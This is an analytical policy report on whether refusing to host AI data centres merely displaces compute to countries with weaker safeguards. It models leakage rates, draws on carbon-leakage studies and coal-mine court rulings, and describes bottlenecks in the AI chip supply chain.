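# Does refusing data centres push AI to countries with weaker safeguards?

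## The argument and the terms it uses

AI companies build and run their models in data centres, large halls of specialised processors with a heavy appetite for electricity. Whether to let them build has become a political fight in the United States, Europe and Australia. Opponents object to the power bills, the water, the noise and sometimes to AI itself. One common reply concerns that last objection. People who make it grant that AI may be dangerous, but say that a country which declines to host data centres does nothing about the danger, because the processors are scarce and will go to some other country that takes less care. (To decline, here, means to refuse investment that is on offer. A fall in investment for other reasons is a different matter.)

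Egan (2026) made this reply most clearly in *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, published on 30 March 2026 in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. She wrote that chip supply will stay tight for the next few years, so a data centre in Australia "wouldn't be adding to global computing power" and would replace one somewhere else. If Australia keeps data centres out, she argued, companies will build them "in countries with less interest in safety and democratic values".

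She made these two claims several paragraphs apart and for different purposes. She used the first to argue that Australian solar and wind would displace dirtier power. Only the second was about AI safety, and the argument examined here needs both. In the print version at The Strategist, the claim about chips links to an article on the silicon shortage by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. The claim about less careful countries, which the safety argument depends on most, has no link or other evidence, though an opinion piece need not footnote every sentence.

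The same print version carries no declaration of interest. Janet Egan works on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and used to work for the Australian government. In August 2026 she told the podcast host Joseph Walker (2026), in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, that no AI lab employs her. But CNAS takes money from companies that build data centres. For the year to September 2023, it listed Google.org among its donors of $250,000 to $499,999, and Amazon Web Services, Meta and Microsoft at $100,000 to $249,999 each. It also listed the Australian defence department as a donor. CNAS says it has sole editorial control over its work. The list is three years old, and the donations are a reason to check the argument, though it would need checking without them.

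### Chips, models and buildings

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. Companies use it mainly for training and inference. In training, which produces the model, the chips process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In inference, the chips run the finished model for users, applying the weights to each new question or task. Egan told Walker that, by outside estimates, a third to a half of the companies' compute goes to training and research. The companies do not publish the figure.

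Training ties a company to a place more firmly than inference does. Egan says companies want to train in one or two very large clusters, which can be far from any city, and that once they have chosen a country, they gain by adding to what they already have there. Inference can run almost anywhere, at small sites or large ones. Her argument for data centres in Australia is therefore mostly about training, at a scale of five to ten gigawatts for a lab that picks the country as its second home. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. Walker put all of Australia's existing data centres, AI or otherwise, at roughly 1.5 gigawatts.

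A powered site is a building with a working electricity supply, ready to receive chips, and time to power is the time from a project's approval to its first operation. Not every data centre is an AI data centre, and the two are hard to distinguish in law. US Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill to halt construction of AI data centres, would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Nat Purser, a policy advocate, objected in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud facilities also meet the second test, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025. A country that refuses such sites therefore also refuses some of the computing used for banking and video streaming.

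A data centre usually involves several parties. A property firm may own the building and rent out space in it. A cloud company may own the chips and sell compute by the hour. An AI lab may rent that compute to train a model that it owns, and its paying users may live on another continent. Sometimes one company fills most of these roles. The host country is the country where the data centre stands, whoever owns or uses it. We can therefore infer little about who controls a data centre from which country hosts it. Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe*, expect US technology companies, and landlords who prefer US cloud companies as tenants, to dominate new building in Europe.

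Hosting AI is also different from using it. A person in a country with no AI data centres can send a question by cable to a model abroad, and Egan does not think the extra milliseconds matter much for models that already take time to reason. A country full of data centres, meanwhile, may have no special claim on the models inside them. Merchant, in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, faults Australia for treating data centres on its soil as sovereignty when it depends on the United States for access to the most advanced systems. Egan rightly warned in The Strategist that opting out of data centres does not mean opting out of AI's consequences. But those consequences come from using AI, so they affect both countries that host data centres and countries that refuse them, and her warning alone does not show that refusing makes the world more dangerous.

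### The premises

In this report, "safeguards" means the rules and practices that reduce harm from AI: testing, incident reporting, security, inspection, and limits on use. The term does not cover environmental rules. The argument has four premises.

1. Companies use the refused chips anyway, in another country.
2. The other country has weaker safeguards.
3. The location of the chips decides which safeguards apply to the AI that runs on them.
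4. A country that hosts data centres gains influence over the terms on which companies run them.

The conclusion is that refusing leaves the world exposed to more risk from AI than hosting would. It needs the first three premises together.

The first is a claim about leakage, a climate policy term for when an activity that one jurisdiction has refused or restricted reappears elsewhere. The leakage rate is the share of refused computing capacity that companies install elsewhere, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Egan expects a high rate, arguing that chips are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits the total, so that more of any other input adds nothing. If chip production is limited and there are powered sites to spare, companies will install every chip that Australia turns away somewhere else, but if powered sites are the scarce input, a refusal will leave some chips waiting to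 be installed.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises lean on each other. Suppose that risk grows in proportion to compute. Let each unit of compute carry a risk *h* in the country that refuses and *e* in the country that takes its place, and let *L* be the leakage rate. For each unit refused, the world loses a risk of *h* and gains one of *L* × *e*. Refusal makes things worse only if

*L* × *e* > *h*.

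With full leakage, refusal raises the risk if safeguards abroad are at all weaker. With a leakage rate of one half, the new location has to be more than twice as risky per unit of compute. If the second or third premise fails, because the other country is just as careful or because the same safeguards apply to the chips wherever they go, then *e* equals *h* and, at worst, refusal leaves the risk unchanged. The weaker conclusion that refusal is pointless needs only full leakage and no better safeguards abroad. The assumption that risk is proportional to compute is crude, because one dangerous model may need only one cluster, and when someone builds it may matter more than the world's total number of chips.

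Egan's later remarks somewhat weaken the second premise. When Walker asked where training would go if Australia did not become the country of choice, Egan accepted Japan as one option and said that companies might also keep more of it in the United States. Without a comparison of what each country requires, it is hard to describe either as having "less interest in safety and democratic values".

People can also mistake evidence about environmental rules for support for the second premise, which concerns AI safeguards. Purser, making the American version of the argument in Asterisk, predicted that companies would move to friendlier places "with weaker environmental standards". Bronwyn Cumbo, an Australian lecturer who favours a pause, conceded in Macquarie University's *Should Australia pause building new data centres?* (2026) that Singapore's pause had sent many developers to less regulated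 markets, but she too was talking about energy and water. The use of dirty power may well move abroad in this way, but this evidence doesn't show whether the chips also escape testing or incident reporting.

The fourth premise, leverage, is a separate reason to host data centres because it could succeed or fail regardless of whether refused chips go to other countries. Leverage here means a host's ability to get terms that an investor would not have offered unasked. Egan expects labs with a real presence in Australia to pay more attention to its policy aims and to work with its AI Safety Institute. The government has taken up the idea. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in July 2026 that Australia "can set the terms" (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*). A consultation paper then raised the possibility of minimum safety and security duties for labs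 that train there (Mondaq, *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation*, 2026).

The first and fourth premises are in tension. If a company can easily put its chips in another country, it can also leave a host that asks for too much. Egan wrote in the same article that Australia needs AI companies more than they need Australia, which would weaken Australia's position in a negotiation. She can hold both premises if the alternatives are good enough to host the chips but bad enough that a company would accept a host's demands to avoid them. That is possible, but it is a narrower claim than either premise alone.

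### The case for refusing

Many people want to refuse data centres for reasons other than AI risk, and the leakage argument does not address those reasons. Thorne and colleagues argue that the European Commission has never shown why Europe needs to triple its capacity. They point to Ireland, where data centres used 23% of the country's electricity last year and, by their figures, added an average of €360 to household bills between 2015 and 2023, while employing 0.1% of the workforce. If the next Irish data centre is built in another country instead, it does not raise Irish bills. The leakage argument applies only to harms that cross borders, which are the harms that matter for AI safety.

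Sanders starts from AI risk. The opening findings of his bill include an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. They also include the March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. A data centre moratorium is a legal halt to new data centres, either for a set time or until a condition is met. His bill would stop building and upgrading until Congress passed laws that, among many other things, required federal approval of AI products before release.

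The strongest case for this kind of refusal is that it delays companies, even if they eventually install the same chips elsewhere. A company that loses a site has to find another, get it approved and connect it to power. The leakage rate doesn't measure this delay because it counts only what companies install in the end. Egan's description of the industry supports this argument. She told Walker that the labs are not very sensitive to price and are in a great hurry, and that some people close to the subject expect AI systems to start improving themselves in 2027. If she is right, a year's delay would take away time, which is what the labs care about most, and give governments an extra year.

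In Asterisk, Purser asked Sanders what a halt in construction would be used for and found no good answer in the bill, whose conditions for ending the halt range from product safety to union jobs and a ban on subsidies. She would rather have Congress fund a body with the power to test advanced models, which requires no halt. Her objection is fair when a halt has so many conditions, but it has less force where the rules are already on their way. Australia's government expects to bring its AI legislation to parliament in early 2027, and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, worries that the country will commit to a generation of building before such safeguards exist. A pause there until the law passes would at least have a definite condition for ending.

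Refusal may also spread. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), at least 15 US states had considered pauses by July 2026 and at least 100 localities had approved them. In November, after midterm elections in which data centres were a major issue, leading House Democrats called for a national halt, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported. The Republican senator Josh Hawley did the same, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Each new refusal removes a place for the chips to go, so the tenth country to refuse may face a different leakage rate from the first. Thorne and colleagues add that if Europe joins the race, it lends the race its approval. But the spread of refusals can also increase leakage for a while. Egan imagines the labs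 turning to Australia partly because they are running into moratoriums in the United States.

In his bill's findings, Sanders cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as supporters of a slowdown. But according to the bill, Hassabis would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei would favour trying to slow down if other countries also did. This is a difficulty for Sanders's side, because no country can meet these conditions by refusing alone, and they reflect the same worry that drives the argument about leakage. Sanders tries to address that worry with an export control, a rule that allows chips to be sold abroad only with a licence or on stated conditions. His bill would bar sales of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The United States can attempt this because it has considerable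 power over the supply of advanced chips. Australia lacks that power, and if it refuses a data centre it has no say over where the chips go next.

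## How much refused computing power reappears elsewhere

When a country refuses a data centre, how much computing power the world loses depends on whether companies elsewhere are short of chips or of powered sites to run them. Companies need both, so the amount they can install in any year is limited by whichever is scarcer. Both are measured here in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power drawn by the chips.

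### Chips, sites and delay

Suppose, for illustration, that chipmakers produce 30 GW of chips in a year and the world has powered sites for 33 GW. Companies install all 30 GW, and 3 GW of site capacity goes unused. If one country then refuses a 1 GW data centre, sites for 32 GW remain and companies still install 30 GW. All of the refused computing power reappears elsewhere, so the leakage rate is 1.

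Now suppose that the world has sites for only 28 GW. Companies install 28 GW of chips and store another 2 GW in warehouses. If the same country refuses the same data centre, the total falls to 27 GW and the leakage rate is 0. When Egan wrote that an Australian data centre would not add to global computing power, she was in effect describing the first situation. Which situation the world is in depends on chip factories and power grids, and could change from year to year.

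The leakage rate also depends on how much computing power is refused in total. In the earlier example with 3 GW of empty sites, suppose five countries refuse 1 GW each. The computing power displaced by the first three refusals fills the empty sites, and the last two refusals each cut the total by 1 GW, leaving 28 GW. The leakage rate for the five together is 0.6. Each country can truthfully say that its refusal would achieve nothing on its own, even though the five together remove 2 GW.

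A spare site also has to suit the company that was refused. Thirty separate buildings of 100 MW each can't substitute for a 3 GW training campus, but inference is easier to place. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a modelling study of global data-centre growth, estimates that 10 to 15 percent of capacity will still face connection delays by 2030, even after energy-system measures to speed up connection. Moving the delayed projects elsewhere would bring more than 95 percent of that capacity online by 2030. Requiring a response to users within 50 milliseconds instead of 100 raises the share still delayed by only about 3 percent. These results suggest that spare sites exist somewhere even when the favoured regions are full. But they describe what companies could do if governments removed barriers to data flows and to building across borders, so they are closer to an upper limit on leakage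 than to a forecast.

So far the refused gigawatt has reappeared at once or not at all. Suppose that it reappears a year late. The leakage rate is still 1, but the world has gone without 1 GW for a year, which is a loss of one gigawatt-year. If chips are worth running for five years after they leave the factory, the late data centre delivers four gigawatt-years instead of five. Over the life of the chips, that is the same as a leakage rate of 0.8. (This assumes that owners retire chips because better ones come along. If chips simply wore out with use, the lost year would come back at the end.)

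Refusing data centres therefore gains time only if there is a shortage of sites to put chips in, and the case for low leakage depends on the same shortage. If 3 GW of finished sites are standing empty, the refused company can move in next month. It may wait longer if the empty sites belong to its competitors, but then the competitors can install the chips, so one company is delayed while the world's total stays the same. Someone who accepts Egan's picture of scarce chips and plentiful sites can't also expect refusals to delay the whole industry much.

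### What happens in a market

The amounts of chips and sites can be treated as fixed for a few months at most. Over longer periods, chipmakers produce more when buyers pay more, and buyers order more when prices fall. Economists measure these responses with elasticities. An elasticity of 0.2 means that a 1 percent change in price changes the quantity by 0.2 percent.

Call the elasticity of chip supply *e_S* and the elasticity of demand in the rest of the world *e_D* (written as a positive number, although demand rises when the price falls). Let *s* be the rest of the world's share of all chips before the refusal, and *Q* the total number of chips. A country refuses some sites, and companies cancel orders for *R* chips. With fewer orders, the price drops by some small fraction *p*. Chipmakers respond by producing *e_S* × *p* × *Q* fewer chips. Buyers elsewhere respond by taking *e_D* × *p*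 × *s* × *Q* more. Between them these two responses have to account for all the cancelled orders:

*R* = *p* × *Q* × (*e_S* + *e_D* × *s*).

The leakage rate is the part that buyers elsewhere take, divided by *R*. The price change and the total cancel out, which leaves

*L* = *e_D* × *s* / (*e_S* + *e_D* × *s*).

The table shows this calculation for a small host, with 2 percent of the world's chips, and a very large one, with 75 percent. In both cases, *e_D* is 1. All the values are illustrative.

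| Elasticity of chip supply | Leakage, small host (*s* = 0.98) | Leakage, very large host (*s* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

If chip supply cannot respond at all, all the refused computing power reappears elsewhere, whichever country refuses it. If supply can respond even a little, the host's size matters, because a larger host leaves fewer buyers elsewhere to take what it refused. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's compute capacity, which would put American leakage at 0.70 with a supply elasticity of 0.2, and at 0.32 with an elasticity of 1. No single country has a share as large as the one in the right-hand column, so reaching it would take a coalition. The formula holds only for small changes. If a host with three quarters of the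 world's chips refused all of them, other countries would need four times as many sites, which they would not have.

The evidence on chip supply is thin, but it points towards the top of the table. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain for AI chips as "highly inelastic", with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, but gives no estimate of the elasticity. Egan is one of the paper's nineteen authors, so it isn't independent support for her argument. Supply can also respond more over time. Existing factories limit how many chips can be made this year, but chipmakers plan new factories around expected orders, so a lasting fall in orders would mean fewer chips later and less leakage. Builders who are short of sites today can also add more over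 time, which would increase leakage. Leakage could therefore rise or fall over the years, depending on whether the supply of chips or sites adjusts faster.

Demand is harder to judge. Egan told Walker that AI labs are not very sensitive to price, which suggests a low *e_D* and less leakage. Halving *e_D* to 0.5 lowers the small host's leakage rate from 0.83 to 0.71. But that reasoning holds only if chip prices adjust until every buyer willing to pay the price gets chips. If chipmakers have sold out and customers are queuing, the next customer takes the refused chips at the same price. Chipmakers then have no reason to produce less, and the leakage rate is 1 whatever their elasticity of supply.

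The two situations from the first model are the extremes of this formula. If chip supply is fixed and buyers elsewhere have room, *e_S* is 0 and *L* is 1. If buyers elsewhere have no free sites, a lower price can't make them install more, so *e_D* and *L* are both 0. If both elasticities are 0, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the only way to find *L* is to count the empty sites.

All of this concerns companies that are still deciding how many chips to order. A company that already owns the chips has spent the money, so a refusal affects only where it installs them. Suppose that the chips for one data centre cost $30 billion and are worth running for five years. Leaving them in a warehouse wastes about $500 million a month. To avoid that, the company will accept expensive electricity, high rent or an inconvenient location, provided that the income from running the chips still covers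 the running costs. Moving the chips doesn't reduce the chipmaker's orders or change the price of chips. Nearly all chips that companies already own will therefore be used elsewhere if another site is available. A refusal can reduce only later orders, if companies come to expect fewer places to build.

### When refusal lowers the risk

Whether a given leakage rate makes refusal harmful depends on the risk per unit of compute at home, *r_H*, and at the alternative site, *r_A*. (These are the earlier *h* and *e*, renamed because *e* now stands for elasticity.) Rearranged, the earlier condition means that refusal lowers the total risk when

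*L* < *r_H* / *r_A*.

With the small host's leakage of 0.83, refusal lowers the risk unless the alternative site is more than 1.2 times as risky as the host. With the very large host's leakage of 0.20, the threshold is five times. If refusal delays chips with a five-year life by one year, the threshold is 1.25 times, even if every chip reappears. So a leakage rate slightly below 1 gives little protection if the alternative site has weaker safeguards, and nobody has measured how much weaker those safeguards are. AI risk has no unit comparable to the tonnes of carbon dioxide that climate researchers count.

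The two sides of the condition are also connected. When a company moves its own chips, the same engineers train the same model under the same company policies, so *r_A* differs from *r_H* only because of local law and security. When the chips reach a new owner through the market, the difference could be much larger in either direction. Chips meant for training a frontier model might go to a bank, or to a lab that tests less. Leakage is therefore most certain when companies move their own chips, but that is also when the risk per chip probably changes least. Such moves are good evidence for a high *L*, but a supporter of the leakage argument still has to show that they make the work more dangerous.

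*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, gives a reason to think refused computing power might reappear elsewhere. It argues that if governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, users turn to offshore providers, hidden infrastructure and illegal supply chains, where auditors can see less. More of the activity stays visible if there is an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud. But the paper relies on scenarios rather than measurements, and it concerns people who want to use models. A large training campus is harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues list detectability as one of the properties that make compute governable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place.

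Companies may also choose the new site because its rules are weak. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to behave strategically, and counts regulatory arbitrage (moving to wherever the rules are lightest) among the dangers. If weak rules attract the refused chips, *r_A* will be higher than the average for the rest of the world. There is less reason to expect this if companies choose sites for cheap power and quick permits.

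The condition rests on the assumption that risk is proportional to compute, so that twice as many chips carry twice the danger. The assumption has some basis. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls spending a lot of compute "a reasonably reliable source of capabilities improvements across domains", and proposes that regulators count the compute that companies use to run a model as well as to train it. But a link between compute and capability doesn't make risk proportional to compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that some small uses of compute, such as specialised military AI, could pose major risks. Refusing gigawatts of data centres would hardly affect those uses.

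The assumption also fails if the danger lies in a single model. Suppose training such a model takes one 5 GW cluster. A refusal that cuts the world's total from 30 GW to 29 GW, with no leakage, leaves plenty of compute to train it. But a refusal that breaks up the only suitable cluster could prevent the training, even if all 5 GW reappear across five smaller sites and *L* is 1. Judging these two refusals by their leakage rates would rank them in the wrong order. However, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* mentions advances in distributed computing. If companies can train one model across several sites, breaking up the cluster achieves less.

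Diminishing returns can also reverse the answer. In a hypothetical world with 30 GW of compute, 1 GW is in a careful country with a risk of 1 per gigawatt, and 29 GW are in places with a risk of 1.5 per gigawatt. The careful country refuses its gigawatt, and half of it reappears abroad. If risk is proportional to compute, the total falls from 44.5 to 44.25, so the refusal helps. If risk instead grows with the square root of the world's compute, multiplied by the average carelessness of the places that host it, the total rises from 8.12 to 8.15. This is because removing half a gigawatt barely changes the square root, while the average gets worse once the careful country no longer hosts any compute. Egan's side is stronger in the second case, and nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

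### Estimates from carbon leakage

Climate economists estimate leakage when a country prices carbon and its factories lose business to countries that don't. They usually divide the rise in emissions outside the group of countries that act by the fall inside it. In the notation used here, this measure equals *L* × *r_A* / *r_H*, so it combines the two quantities that the condition above keeps separate. If production moves to a plant that emits twice as much per tonne of steel, the measure doubles. Acting alone raises total emissions only when the measure is above 100 percent.

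Most estimates are far below that. In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2013) collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. When the countries that acted did not tax the carbon in their imports, the estimates ranged from 2 to 41 percent, typically between 5 and 25, with a mean of 14. With such a tax, the mean was 6 percent. With other assumptions held equal, the tax lowered leakage by 6 percentage points. Branger and Quirion wrote that leakage above 100 percent was possible in theory but well above any estimate in the literature.

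Later work has widened the range. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found modelled rates from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27. (A negative rate means emissions fell elsewhere too, for instance because clean technology spread.) Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used data on many countries to derive rates for manufacturing. Their median was 3 percent and their mean 14, with much higher rates for small open economies. That fits the formula, in which a small host has an *s* close to 1. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the models they reviewed, where covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points.

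There are good reasons to expect a figure above 14 percent for data centres. A carbon price leaves most factories open, and some of the fall in emissions comes from cleaner production at home, which competitors abroad don't offset. A refused data centre has no cleaner version that could stay, so all of its capacity could be built elsewhere. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt, gives several reasons why studies of past policies have found little leakage: factories are hard to move, carbon prices have mostly been low, and governments have protected exposed industries. Low leakage under these mild policies is therefore weak evidence about what happens after a ban.

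Observed data also show leakage through investment, the route by which refusing a data centre would cause it. Chen and colleagues looked separately at studies of what firms did after carbon trading began. They found a significant effect on investment, but no significant effect on trade in goods, or overall on firms shifting emissions between their own subsidiaries. Firms under the European and Chinese schemes put more of their new business outside the regulated areas, especially in industries that can move easily or that need less capital. Modellers tend to miss this because they assume that capital stays where it is. The finding rests on four studies, some of which counted subsidiaries instead of emissions. Data centres also need a great deal of capital, which may make them less likely to move, but much of that capital is chips, which companies can fly to another country.

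### The coal-mine rulings

Courts have examined an argument similar to the leakage argument from mining companies, which say that if a government refuses their mine, someone else will dig the coal. Critics call this the "drug dealer's defence". Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* notes that variations of it have been accepted elsewhere. It failed in two well-known cases, for reasons that are relevant to data centres.

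The first was about Rocky Hill, a coal mine that Gloucester Resources wanted to open in New South Wales. The company's expert argued that Australian mines meet some of the highest environmental standards in the world, so pushing mining abroad could raise emissions. Egan makes the same argument about chips. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused the mine, and its chief judge, Preston, held that the company had not shown this leakage would happen. Experts had agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand for this type of coal. Any production that moved would probably go to mines under the same rules. Preston also found it uncertain whether India or Indonesia would open a new mine instead. That would depend on prices and supplies, on which he had no evidence, and on whether those countries followed Australia's lead.

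Preston's first reason is a stronger reply to the claim about standards than to the claim about quantity. If other Australian mines supply the same coal, steelmakers burn just as much of it, and *L* could be close to 1 with *r_A* equal to *r_H*. Refusing the mine would then make little difference to the climate, although Preston wrote that it would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. His decision did not depend on this, because he held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it and counted the emissions as a further reason. Egan's concession that training might go to Japan or stay in the United States has a similar effect on the leakage argument. It remains plausible that the chips will reappear, but the claim that they will do so somewhere with weaker safeguards is weak.

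Preston drew on an American ruling from 2017, *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management*. The bureau had leased out land for coal mining on the assumption that the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere if it refused. The appeals court found no support for this assumption in the bureau's records. The bureau had not compared the price of coal from the leased land with the price of other coal, although the difference would affect how much of the lost coal buyers would replace. The court also called the assumption itself irrational, because it contradicted basic supply and demand.

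The second case came from England, where a government minister had approved a mine at Whitehaven, in West Cumbria, to dig more than 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking. An expert for the mine's opponents estimated that burning it would release about 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company said the mine would not add to total emissions, because American mines would lose their European customers and leave about the same amount of coal in the ground. In *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, the High Court judge Holgate (2024) quashed the approval. He considered only whether the minister's decision was lawful, not whether the mine was a good idea. The minister had accepted in several places that the new coal would replace American coal only in part, but had then concluded that total emissions would not materially change. Holgate could not reconcile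 the two positions. The minister had also ignored evidence that buyers in Asia would want the American coal that Europe no longer needed.

Even when most of a refused project is replaced elsewhere, the part that isn't replaced can be large. If, for example, four fifths of the Whitehaven coal had replaced American coal, the remaining fifth would still have added 44 million tonnes of emissions. That is more than twenty times the 1.85 million tonnes that the company expected from running the mine after its efforts to cut emissions. Similarly, for data centres, a leakage rate of 0.8 is high, but refusing 5 GW would still reduce the worldwide total by 1 GW.

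The coal cases cannot settle the matter for chips, however, because refusing a mine takes away supply, while refusing a data centre takes away somewhere to use the supply. For a mine the formula turns round:

*L* = *e_S* × *s* / (*e_D* + *e_S* × *s*),

where *e_S* and *s* now describe the other mines, and *e_D* describes all the buyers of coal. If other mines cannot expand, refused coal stays out of the market and leakage is low. If chipmakers cannot expand, refused chips go to someone else and leakage is high. The American court's appeal to supply and demand therefore counts against the mining companies, but it can count in Egan's favour.

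If powered sites are scarcer than chips, not all of the refused computing power reappears elsewhere. A host that refuses a data centre withholds the scarce input, as a country that refuses a coal mine does, so the coal version of the formula applies with sites in place of coal. For a small host, if the elasticity of sites elsewhere is 0.5 and the elasticity of companies' demand for sites is 1, the leakage rate is 0.33. With the same host and demand, but with fixed chip supply and spare sites abroad, the rate is 1.

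Preston also objected that if a mine's impact is unacceptable, the chance that another mine might cause the same impact does not make it acceptable. This principle about responsibility does not depend on any elasticity, and someone who believes that training frontier AI is wrong could use it to refuse a data centre. But Preston was answering a claim that the harm would be the same elsewhere. Egan claims that it would be greater, so a government that cares about the total harm has to ask for evidence rather than dismiss the claim on principle.

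## Whether chips or electricity limit the build-out

All the capacity of a refused data centre gets built elsewhere only if the world runs short of chips before it runs short of sites with power. Egan expects chips to be the tighter limit for the next few years, but people who buy and make them have publicly contradicted each other about this. One reason is that an AI chip combines several products from different factories, and the scarcest of them has changed from year to year.

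### How companies make an AI chip

Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres wide. A factory, or fab, prints circuits on the wafer and gets dozens of dies from it, the small rectangles that do the calculating. These are called logic dies, to distinguish them from memory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but pay a contractor to make the dies, nearly always the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Its advanced processes have names like 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

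New capacity to make logic chips takes years to build. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). In July, he said that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the capacity for it and reaching full output takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC usually stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometre chips. New 3-nanometre fabs are due to start production in Taiwan in early 2027 and early 2028, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan in 2028, according to the Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

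The logic dies need data quickly, and they get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside them. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. They can switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM needs more wafer capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that each bit of HBM takes about three times as much as a bit of ordinary memory, rising towards four times with the newest type. Memory makers are also short of cleanrooms, the dust-free factory floors that have to be built before any machines are installed. A supplier also has to pass Nvidia's tests for each generation of chip. One that fails usually waits for the next generation, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026).

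The next step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base so that they work as one chip. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through TSMC's CoWoS process. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity rose almost fivefold in about the time it takes to build one fab. Designers can also use contractors such as Amkor, which do similar work, or Intel's competing process.

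Finally, contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, fit the chips into servers and the servers into racks, together with ordinary processors, network switches and cooling. One of Nvidia's newest racks holds 72 AI chips. Assembly hasn't been the main complaint, but some of the other parts compete with AI chips for scarce wafers, because Nvidia's latest processors and switches also come from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. Epoch allows about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and a shipped chip in its detailed method, and 16 in its shorter summary. On either figure, a chip whose logic die leaves the fab in spring needs a powered site by the end of summer.

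### Which part has been scarcest

Epoch estimated how much of the world's supply of logic, memory and packaging the four big chip designers used in 2025. Companies don't publish these figures, so Epoch worked out the number of chips sold from the designers' revenue, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It multiplied those numbers by the logic, memory and packaging in each type of chip, allowing for chips that fail in production, and divided the results by total supply. It estimated the supply of logic by dividing TSMC's revenue by a likely price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3-nanometre wafers. For memory, it relied mainly on Micron's figure of $35 billion for the 2025 market, and for packaging it used analysts' reports. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch ran the calculation thousands of times with different values and reported the middle result.

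The four designers took more than 90 percent of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic. Epoch infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chips that year. This makes sense if AI companies could have outbid phone makers for more logic wafers, but could have gained little packaging by outbidding other buyers.

But AI chip designers would take most of this kind of packaging and memory even in a glut, because few other companies want it, so their high share doesn't prove a shortage. Evidence of a shortage has to come from queues and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic, packaging and memory as all tight since 2023, so logic was probably scarce too, though less so than the other two.

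By March 2026, Chiam and his co-authors thought the worst shortage had moved to logic chips. Their article, published by SemiAnalysis, appears to be the one Egan linked to to support her claim about chips. They expected AI to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures can't be compared directly with Epoch's 12 percent, which covers only AI chips from four designers and includes the larger 5-nanometre supply. Chiam and his co-authors also counted ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers. But much of the change is real, because Nvidia and Amazon are moving their main AI chips from the 5-nanometre family to 3-nanometre in 2026, and Google began doing so in 2025. All three now compete with Apple and other phone companies for the same production lines.

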